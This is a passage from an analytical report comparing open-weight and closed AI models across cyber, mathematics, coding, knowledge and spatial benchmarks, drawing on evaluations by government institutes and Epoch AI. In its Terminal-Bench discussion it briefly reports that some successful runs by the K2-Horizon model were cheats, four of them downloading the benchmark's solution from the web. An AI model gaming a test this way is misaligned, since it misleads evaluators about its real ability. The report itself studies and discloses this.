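CAISI then combines the results into one ability score per model, using a simplified item response formula that assumes tasks differ only in difficulty. The five areas are weighted equally, as are the benchmarks within each area. The May 2026 fit used 16 benchmarks, some of them older, and 35 models. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of just under 30 points. On a task that V4 Pro solves 50% of the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

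The lag comes from comparing these scores with release dates. CAISI compares US models with Chinese ones rather than closed models with open-weight ones, but the two comparisons are largely the same because the leading Chinese models it tested had open weights.

### From DeepSeek V3.1 to GLM-5.2

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V3.1 in September 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November. CAISI called K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1, though it was the most capable Chinese model at the time. The report did not estimate K2 Thinking's lag in months. On SWE-bench Verified, V3.1 solved 54.8% of the problems and K2 Thinking 56.2%, while Claude Opus 4, then five and a half months old, solved 66.7%. K2 Thinking also trailed Opus 4 on both cyber tests and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on one of them.

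K2 Thinking compared better with closed models in mathematics, where it solved 93.1% of a set of problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, ahead of GPT-5 (91.8%) and far ahead of Opus 4 (82.2%). Depending on the subject, it had either caught up with a closed model three months old or still trailed one nearly six months old.

The eight-month estimate comes from CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026. CAISI judged the model similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 260 days before V4 Pro. In its own report, DeepSeek had put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. The scores below are percentages from CAISI's May and July evaluations.

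| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32 (estimated from part of the test) | 39.3 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (software, secret) | 44 | 41.7 | 60 | 78 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74 | 75.3 | 79 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74 | 74.5 | 72 | 79 |
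| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90 | 91.4 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 98.6 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95.5 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 97.8 | 94 | 99 |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience. It lost by 14 to 17 points on the cyber test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which DeepSeek's report had featured.

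V4 Pro also did well on cost. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model CAISI found with similar ability and price. On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI left out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons, so the comparison gives little information about the tests on which V4 Pro was weakest.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, was closer to the frontier. CAISI found it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, a little over four months old. Z.ai had claimed that its coding ability fell between that of Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6 and no better than V4 Pro.

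The fall from eight months to six is weak evidence that open-weight models were catching up faster, because CAISI had changed its tests. The July fit used 15 benchmarks, none of which measured abstract reasoning. It no longer included ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark on which V4 Pro had trailed Opus 4.6 by the most.

### Eight months and four months in the same May

CAISI and Epoch AI put the best open-weight models at nearly the same level, so harder or more secret tests at CAISI do not seem to explain the difference between its eight months and Epoch AI's four. When V4 Pro came out, the top open-weight model on the Epoch Capabilities Index was Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier. In Epoch AI's May scores, K2.6 has 151.6 and GPT-5 has 150.0. CAISI had likewise matched V4 Pro with GPT-5.

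The organisations differ in how they convert that level into a lag in months. The table shows the results of four counting rules for K2.6 on its release date, 20 April 2026, using only Epoch AI's scores.

| Rule | Date on the closed side | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Age of GPT-5, which K2.6 narrowly beat | 7 August 2025 | 256 days (8.4 months) |
| Interpolation between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | 24 September 2025 | 208 days (6.8 months) |
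| Age of Gemini 3 Pro, the first clearly stronger model | 18 November 2025 | 153 days (5.0 months) |
| Age of GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), if a near-tie counts as a match | 11 December 2025 | 130 days (4.3 months) |

The choice of rule matters so much here because the closed frontier hardly moved between August and mid-November 2025. GPT-5.1, released on 13 November, scored slightly below GPT-5. Five days later, Gemini 3 Pro raised the record by about three points. An open-weight model slightly better than GPT-5 was therefore either more than eight months behind or only five, depending on whether one counts from the release of GPT-5 or that of Gemini 3 Pro, which it had not passed.

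CAISI named the closed model with the most similar ability, which is close to the first rule. Epoch AI tolerates near-ties, so its headline figure is close to the last rule's. The same abilities can produce both results. The choice of tests may also have some effect, but it isn't needed to explain the four-month difference.

The results for GLM-5.2 support this reading. The first closed model to reach its level on Epoch AI's index was Gemini 3 Pro, which is 210 days older. Its closest match in CAISI's evaluation was GPT-5.2, which is 187 days older. When near-ties on Epoch AI's index are not counted as matches, the two estimates differ by less than a month, and CAISI's is shorter.

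### Cyber evaluations

The government institutes have the most data on cyber skills, partly because defenders can use the open-weight lag to estimate how long they have before anyone can download abilities that closed developers still control.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. AISI's unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months. The new estimate is based on two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and two kinds of test.

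The first kind consists of 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, at four levels from technical beginner to expert. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second kind simulates a whole corporate network of about 20 machines, in which the model must work through 32 steps on its own, a task AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

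The lag was longer on long tasks, but AISI treats that as the weaker finding because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the cyber skill for a step or because it lost track of a long plan. If the second explanation is right, the longer lag reflects a weakness in sustained work of any kind.

AISI found that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at a simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. V4 Pro's saving is far larger than the one CAISI measured, mainly because CAISI compared it with a small, cheap closed model. Another reason is that long runs consist mostly of re-read input, for which DeepSeek charged about 1.5 cents per million tokens in May. AISI's real costs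 may have differed because it rented the open-weight models from other providers.

All the closed models in these matches predate April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat that jump. Doing so could easily take longer than the 4 to 7 months measured for earlier models.

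### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after K3's launch and four days before Moonshot published the weights. It does not give K3's lag in months. On the network simulation, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the simulation in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

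The other test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that scores how far a model gets in exploiting each of 41 known software flaws. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models averaged 76.2%. K3 never reached the most severe level, which those American models reached on 20 of the 41 tasks.

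CAISI's other results suggest that K3 was roughly three to five months behind closed models at launch. K3 scored above GLM-5.2, which CAISI had matched with Opus 4.6, from February, but below the 41% that GPT-5.5, from April, had reached on ExploitBench in the GLM-5.2 assessment. This estimate assumes that the K3 and GLM-5.2 assessments are comparable. They are not perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other. UK AISI and CAISI also caution that K3's overall cyber score has an unusually wide interval because it rests on ExploitBench alone. K3's hosting arrangements limited the tests they could run.

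The Decoder suggested that K3's training data may explain why it scored well overall but poorly on cyber tests. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced cyber requests, so any such training data would contain few examples of advanced cyber work. The theory fits K3 but not GLM-5.2. Zvi's *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* describes GLM-5.2 as distilled from Claude, yet its cyber lag in CAISI's tests was shorter than its overall lag.

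Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, three weeks after the K3 assessment, and promised to release the weights about two weeks later. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai kept the same base model and expanded only the later stages of training. These are Z.ai's own figures, though its score for GLM-5.2 matches the government institutes' result.

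Jaeho Lee and Barry found a 6 to 7 month cyber lag for GLM-5.3, a result dated 16 October 2026 in Epoch AI's list of its work, *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI built the underlying index from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Most of them measure the same type of skill as ExploitBench, so the index covers a narrower range of work than AISI's tasks.

It seems more plausible that those months run back from the day of the estimate in October than from GLM-5.3's launch. Counted from October, they lead to the weeks around the launch of Mythos Preview in April. Counted from GLM-5.3's launch, they lead to the weeks around the release of Opus 4.6 in February, but both government institutes had already found GLM-5.2 roughly level with Opus 4.6 on short tasks, and GLM-5.3 was much stronger. If the October count is right, GLM-5.3 was only four or five months behind when it came out, and the Epoch AI figure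 is compatible with AISI's.

A November test favoured open-weight models more strongly. The Israeli security company A Security had seven models look for planted flaws in web applications it had built for the test, so none of the models could have trained on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% per run. The other four models, also closed, did worse. Each application had only 14 flaws, so the gap between 93% and 86% is one flaw. The test included no Anthropic models, and the company ran every model inside its own four-agent system. The results are good evidence that open-weight models can do this job in a suitable harness, but they don't show how those models compare with the whole closed frontier.

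### Objections to the government results

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a May issue of the Interconnects newsletter, object that V4 Pro's large deficit comes from three of CAISI's nine tests: the cyber test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of the cyber test and estimated the rest, outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the official leaderboard.

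This matters because of how CAISI weighted the tests. The cyber test and ARC-AGI-2 were each the only test in their area that V4 Pro took, and PortBench shared software engineering with one other. If CAISI's equal weighting of areas applies to those nine tests, these three together carried half the total weight. The statistical fit adds to their influence, because in this kind of model a task carries information about ability in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of solving it. A task that V4 Pro solves 44% of the time therefore carries about eight times as much information as one it solves 97% of the time.

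However, removing the three tests would not give a better estimate. Most of the remaining tests are so easy for current models that they barely separate V4 Pro from GPT-5.5, and their questions are public. CAISI also chose the set in advance. Its eight-month estimate is best read as mostly describing cyber work, long programming tasks and puzzles, with little bearing on mathematics or science.

Florian Brand and Nathan Lambert also criticize the harness. CAISI and Epoch AI test models in simple, standard set-ups with fixed token budgets, whereas developers train their models to work in products such as Claude Code. The newsletter notes, for example, that results on benchmarks of this kind suggest models can't yet move a whole application to another programming language, though someone had already done so for Bun, a widely used piece of software, with a million changed lines. Better harnesses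 would raise the scores of closed models too, so the effect on the lag isn't obvious. Brand thinks open-weight models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

AISI repeated its short-task test with all 96 short tasks in its collection and 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. At least for short cyber tasks, a tight token budget did not hold the open-weight models back. CAISI has not published a similar check for its programming tests, and it acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, harness and token budgets.

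Evaluators could also get higher scores from open-weight models by preparing them better. AISI says it did no special tuning for them, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai on its mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. A change of that size on SWE-bench Verified would have put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. Zvi argues the opposite, that benchmarks show open-weight models at their best because these models usually do worse in every other respect except price and speed. He nonetheless put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on its core tasks, the same range that AISI found for cyber skills.

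In the cyber tests, the evaluators switched off the closed developers' system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary customers can't do that, so for them open-weight models may be closer to closed models than the lag implies, or even ahead on tasks that the closed models refuse.

CAISI also works for the government of one of the two countries it compares, and that government has an interest in the outcome. The published results show little sign of bias, though. CAISI reported the tests on which Chinese models won, and it estimated a slightly shorter lag for GLM-5.2 than the one on Epoch AI's index. AISI's own tests also showed GLM-5.2 matching the closed model Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, as CAISI had found. That agreement is reassuring, although the British institute is CAISI's partner and not neutral. Outsiders can't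 rerun PortBench, because its contents must stay secret to protect against contamination.

Neither institute seems to have published a new lag estimate since July 2026. The US government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the center's first joint benchmark with the company Scale AI contains 600 chemistry questions that are new to models. Scale had already run about 30 frontier models on it, so a comparison of open-weight and closed models in chemistry may follow.

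## Differences between mathematics, code and knowledge

The gap between open-weight and closed models varies widely by subject, which a single lag figure averages out. Soon after its launch in July 2026, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead a ranking of front-end code (the code that makes web pages), ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest set of problems, K3 scored only about 39%, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic came close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

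For each kind of work, the table lists one closed model and the first open-weight model on record that matched it on the same test. Each lag ends on the day the open model's weights were released.

| Kind of work | Test | Closed model | First open-weight match | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | AIME 2024 | o1-preview, 12 Sept 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview, 27 Nov 2024 | 2.5 |
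| Research mathematics | FrontierMath | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 Dec 2025 | None by mid-July 2026; Kimi K3 fell short | More than 7 |
| Short programs | LiveCodeBench | o1, 17 Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 Jan 2025 | 1.1 |
| Web pages | Code Arena: Frontend | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Kimi K3, 27 July 2026 | 1.6 |
| Software repairs | SWE-bench Verified, run by CAISI | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 24 April 2026, or an untested model before it | 5.5 to 11 |
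| Command-line work | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 (0.3 points short) | 1.8 |
| Long software tasks | METR time horizon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 6 Nov 2025 | More than 8 |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | o1-preview, 12 Sept 2024 | R1-Zero, 20 Jan 2025 | 4.3 |
| Expert questions, probably with tools | Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 6 Nov 2025 | 3.0 |
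| Spatial reasoning | Epoch AI's furniture test | Closed frontier of early 2026 | Best open-weight model of Sept 2026 | About 7 |

Some rows are more reliable than others. The lags for contest mathematics, short programs and GPQA date from the few months after o1, when reasoning models were new and small budgets brought large gains, and they rest on developers' own scores. The SWE-bench row is a range because CAISI published few evaluations of open-weight models. Kimi K2 Thinking still trailed Opus 4 five and a half months after Opus 4's release, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was ahead of Opus 4 eleven months after that release. K3's results are clearer evidence that the lag depends on the subject, since they come from one model within a few weeks.

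### Mathematics

The best open-weight models now score close to the best closed ones on school mathematics contests. A score table on the site AlphaNeural gives GLM-5.2 99.2% on AIME 2026, against 98.3% for GPT-5.5 and 95.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. On the harder HMMT contest of February 2026, GLM-5.2 trailed both by about four points. Very small models also do well. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes six fully open models unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The version with 3.7 billion parameters solved 90.8% of AIME 2026, while R1, released in January 2025 with 671 billion parameters, solved about 80% of AIME 2024. However, the small model came out after AIME 2026 and could have been trained on its questions.

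FrontierMath is much harder. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can run Python code and use up to a million tokens, and it must submit a short program that returns the answer. All but 12 of the 338 problems are secret. K3 solved 16 of Tier 4's 41 secret problems (39%). scaling01 found K3 still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old when K3 launched.

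Leaks seem unlikely to explain most of a gap of about 50 points. OpenAI has access to part of FrontierMath, which could inflate its models' scores, but Anthropic has no such access and its models also came close to 90%.

Comparisons with older FrontierMath scores need more care. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more after finding errors in 42% of the set. If many of those errors were wrong answers in the key, the old scores understated the gap, because a strong model would lose more points than a weak one. For example, if a fifth of the answers were wrong, a model that could solve 90% of the problems would score 72% and one that could solve 40% would score 32%, reducing the gap from 50 points to 40.

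Contest and FrontierMath problems end in an answer that a program can check, but reviews of research papers don't. The K2-Horizon team built MathErrataBench to test models on such reviews. Each model read 200 mathematics preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, and listed the errors it found. The answer key contains 717 issues, most of which the team found through the preprint authors' corrections in later versions.

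| Model | Access | All 717 issues | The 47 serious issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 77.4% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 54.1% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 53.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 51.9% | 78.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 51.5% | 89.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 48.8% | 68.1% |

GLM-5.3 is 26 points behind Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, but only three issues behind Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released after GLM-5.3's launch. The lag is therefore close to zero if Astra is excluded, but none of the six open-weight models has matched Astra. Together they found 526 distinct issues, while Astra alone found 555.

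Some of Astra's lead comes from the scoring, which didn't penalise false alarms. Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, while the other models reported between 2 and 7. The gap was much smaller on serious errors, where Astra found 45 of 47 and GLM-5.3 found 42. The comparison with the other closed models slightly favours GLM-5.3, because the team ran it at maximum reasoning effort but ran Sol and Fable 5.1 at medium.

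### Code

Open-weight models have come closest to the frontier on short, self-contained pieces of code. K3 scored 1,679 in the front-end ranking, against 1,631 for Fable 5. If the ranking uses the usual rating formula, people shown one page by each model would prefer K3's about 57% of the time. scaling01 also puts K3 level with Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests how well models write fast code for graphics chips.

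Moonshot's launch material also showed strong results on code. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 reported benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 noticed that the list had no serious test of mathematics, and concluded only that K3's coding ability was comparable to that of American frontier models.

Small models can write short programs. Granite 4.2 3B, an open-weight model with about 3 billion parameters, scores 69.7% on LiveCodeBench in *K2-Horizon*'s comparison. R1 and o1 scored 65.9% and 63.4% in January 2025, on a different selection of problems. The newer test uses problems that were public by April 2025, so some of the gain could come from memorization.

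SWE-bench Verified now shows a similar pattern. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model solved 72.4% of its problems, close to the 74% that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro in a different harness. Such a small model is unlikely to program nearly as well as V4 Pro, so the test probably no longer distinguishes well between the top-scoring models. GLM-5.2 still scored 18 points below Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's secret test of rewriting whole programs.

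On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, GLM-5.2 scored 77.9%, against 78.2% for GPT-5.5, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B later reached 79.8%. Closed models have since scored higher. Tom's Hardware reports that GPT-6 Astra led another tester's Terminal-Bench table on 11 September 2026 with 87.3%, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 85.0%.

The K2-Horizon team's training record shows how quickly a developer can raise this kind of score. Its largest model, with 375 billion parameters, passed 37.8% of the Terminal-Bench attempts before reinforcement learning and 46.1% after it, though that training included no tasks of this type. A final round of supervised training raised the score to 70.2%. Other open-weight models, mainly Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrote the examples for that round, which included sessions in the harness that Terminal-Bench uses. Some of what the model learned was simple,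 such as waiting when the terminal stalled instead of repeatedly sending interrupt commands, and writing commands in the format the harness accepts.

The team then used GPT-5.6 Sol to check all 500 successful attempts for cheating. Sol flagged 24, including four in which the model had downloaded the benchmark's solution from the web. Counting those 24 as failures lowers the score to 66.9%. This drop is smaller than the gaps between K2-Horizon and most of the leading models, but larger than the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

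Limits on the number of steps can also distort the measured lag. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on reading a report on a hacking campaign, searching security logs for traces of it and writing a rule to detect it. The benchmark normally stops a model after 70 messages and gives it zero for the whole task, even if it completed some steps. Under that limit Kimi K3 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, well within the margin of error. With up to 300 messages, DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 0.51 to about 0.62. GLM-5.3-Flash came first with 0.74 and cost $2 for all 50 tasks, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 and cost $50. In another run GLM-5.3-Flash scored 0.70, so the order at the top means little, but open-weight models clearly weren't behind on this job.

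### Time horizons

METR's time horizons suggest a longer lag. A reader of *How far behind are open models?* reported that Kimi K2 Thinking had a 50% horizon of 58 minutes, level with the eight-month-old Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Bad hosting may have lowered the result, but low numerical precision alone probably didn't, because Moonshot designed the model to run on 4-bit numbers and measured its published scores that way, according to the company's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*.

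Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months, also fitted to METR's data, is about half as long. In late May 2026 K2 Thinking was still the last Chinese model METR had evaluated. If Mozilla had few newer results to work with, its September estimate depends heavily on how fast it assumed open-weight models had improved since then. With horizons $H$ and a closed doubling time $T_{\text{closed}}$, the lag is

$$\text{lag}=T_{\text{closed}}\times\log_2\!\left(\frac{H_{\text{closed}}}{H_{\text{open}}}\right)$$

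Mozilla put the time horizon of closed models at 8 to 12 hours and its doubling time at 5.5 months. Suppose the closed horizon is 10 hours. If the open-weight horizon started at 58 minutes in November 2025 and doubled every 3.9 months, which is Mozilla's rate, it would have reached about 5.5 hours by 1 September 2026. The lag would then be 4.7 months, close to Mozilla's 4.4. If open-weight models had improved only as fast as closed ones, their horizon would be 3.3 hours and the lag 8.8 months. So Mozilla's estimate of the lag depends mostly on how fast open-weight models improved in 2026. Their Terminal-Bench results make fast improvement plausible, but Terminal-Bench doesn't measure time horizons.

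### Knowledge

On knowledge tests, the lag depends on whether the model can look things up. 42neurons' *Kimi K2 Thinking's benchmark performance* cites a score of 51% for K2 Thinking on Humanity's Last Exam, against 42% for the best closed model. Seven months later, GLM-5.2 scored 40.5% without tools, so the 51% almost certainly came from a run with web search or other software. In AlphaNeural's table, GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 9.3 points without tools and 3.2 points with them.

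R1 trailed o1 by the most on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, the simplest form of knowledge. This is unsurprising, because a model can work out the answer to a contest problem, but it must have read and stored a fact such as the year a minor painter was born.

Reinforcement learning adds little factual knowledge. In DeepSeek's method, a question on which all 16 attempts fail has no effect on the model. If a model guesses a painter's birth year at random from 100 possible years, it has about a 15% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. Even then, it learns only that painter's date. In pretraining, by contrast, a model learns to predict text by processing trillions of tokens, and a larger model can store more of the information they contain.

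*K2-Horizon* reports results for small and large open-weight models that can be used to test this. The recall column below shows the percentage of correct answers on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Models get a higher caution score if they decline to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

| Model | Parameters, billions (active per token) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond | Recall | Caution score |
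|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 (all) | 79.8 | 90.5 | 15.6 | 69.7 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32 (all) | 62.6 | 82.8 | 18.2 | 69.7 |
| K2-Horizon 36B | 36 (4) | 58.6 | 80.8 | 18.8 | 69.2 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 375 (23) | 70.2 | 87.3 | 23.0 | 74.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 (40) | 77.9 | 89.5 | 24.3 | 73.7 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 30 (all) | 51.7 | 83.5 | 27.0 | 18.1 |
| Inkling | 975 (41) | 55.1 | 87.2 | 41.6 | 32.3 |
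| GPT-5.6 Terra (closed) | undisclosed | 75.7 | 89.6 | 45.5 | 10.2 |

Qwen3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, does slightly better on Terminal-Bench and GPQA than GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion, but recalls far fewer facts. Among the five cautious models at the top of the table, recall rises with total size, from 15.6–18.8% at around 30 billion parameters to 23–24% at several hundred billion. Among the open-weight models that guess more freely, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling recalls 41.6%, against 27.0% for Meta's much smaller Muse Glimmer.

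The two middle-sized K2-Horizon models are useful to compare because the team trained them on the same data and neither went through reinforcement learning. The 36-billion version uses about a seventh as many parameters per token as the other, but the two recall almost the same share of facts. Factual recall therefore seems to depend much more on a model's total number of parameters than on how many it uses per token.

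Model size explains only part of the difference in recall. MiniMax M3, which has 428 billion parameters, recalls 16.7%, no more than models a tenth of its size, though it is also the most cautious of the large models. Training data must explain some of the rest. The comparison can't give a lag in months, because it uses the cheaper closed models from each family, and the flagships would probably recall more.

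GPQA scores now depend less on recall. *The Price of Progress* found that in November 2025 dense open-weight models, which use all their parameters for every token, seemed stuck at an error rate of about 40%. Qwen3.8 27B, also a dense model, gets 9.5% wrong. Its score must come largely from better reasoning, since it stores few facts.

### Spatial reasoning

Epoch AI tests visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photos from the assembly of three pieces of IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and in September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about seven months behind. If the score rose steadily, seven months would correspond to about 36 points. Each photo is worth 1.7 points, so chance affects the score less than on a single AIME.

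Open-weight developers may simply have started working on images later. Artificial Analysis (2025) lists Kimi K2 Thinking, the leading Chinese model of November 2025, as text-only. By July 2026, 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported for K3 tested vision.

### Why the lags differ

The most common explanation is that open-weight developers catch up fastest where a program can check the answers, because reinforcement learning works best there. This fits contest mathematics and short programs. It fits FrontierMath less easily, because the lag there is long even though a program checks the answers. The supply of training problems may explain the lag. R1's training used about 26,000 checkable mathematics questions. Problems that take a specialist hours or days to write and solve are far too expensive to collect on that scale, and closed developers can probably afford more of them.

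On MathErrataBench, GLM-5.3 came within three points of three leading closed models, which complicates the explanation further. The K2-Horizon team notes that most open datasets contain little research mathematics with a reliable check, so all open-weight models should do badly at reviewing papers. Only Astra was far ahead, and nobody outside OpenAI knows why.

Model size explains much of factual recall but not the lag in mathematics. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, but did poorly on FrontierMath. scaling01 cites estimates of around 1.5 trillion for Opus 4.8 and close to 3 trillion for GPT-5.5, so K3 was probably not much smaller than the closed models that beat it.

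scaling01 offers other reasons for fast progress on the popular tests: following is easier than leading, developers can train towards visible benchmarks, and some may have trained on closed models' outputs. All of these predict a short lag in everyday coding, so the scores can't tell them apart. K2-Horizon's gains from other models' terminal sessions do show that learning from outputs works well for command-line tasks.

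Ihle's study suggested that data from paying customers gives closed developers an advantage on real work. If so, the advantage should show in office tasks. On GDPval-AA, which rates models on professional assignments, GLM-5.2 scored 1,498 in *K2-Horizon*'s comparison and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1,584, which implies that judges would prefer Sonnet's work about 62% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra scored about the same as GLM-5.2, at 1,503. These gaps are modest, but neither closed model is its developer's best. A better model would win more often with or without customer data, so a larger gap wouldn't show that the data helped. Isolating its effect would take two models that differ only in whether their developer trained them on customers' work, and outsiders have no such pair.

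## Chinese and Western open-weight models

Since the end of 2024, nearly all the open-weight models near the frontier have been Chinese. Estimates of the open-weight lag therefore mostly measure how far a few Chinese companies trail a few American ones. In December 2026, the best open-weight model from the United States was about three months further behind the frontier than the best from China.

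### Who has held the open-weight lead

The table uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) up to September 2026 and Raschka's figures after that, except for DeepSeek-V3, which set an open-weight record on the Artificial Analysis index in yaroslavvb's data.

| Lead began | Open-weight leader | Developer | Time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | About 5 months |
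| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, then R1 and R1-0528 | DeepSeek (China) | About 7 months |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B, July version | Alibaba (China) | 129 days |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 57 days |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI (China) | 70 days |
| 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Z.ai (China) | 13 days |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 57 days |
| 16 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 41 days |
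| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3, then K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 129 days by 3 December |

The order among the Chinese companies depends on the index. In Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, Qwen3-235B led Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking by only 0.2 points, so Moonshot may actually have taken the lead in November 2025. On 30 April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro level at 54, two points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro is a record holder on a later version of the same index, so it must have overtaken K2.6 when Artificial Analysis changed the tests. A Chinese company led in this period, whichever index is used.

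### The Western lag

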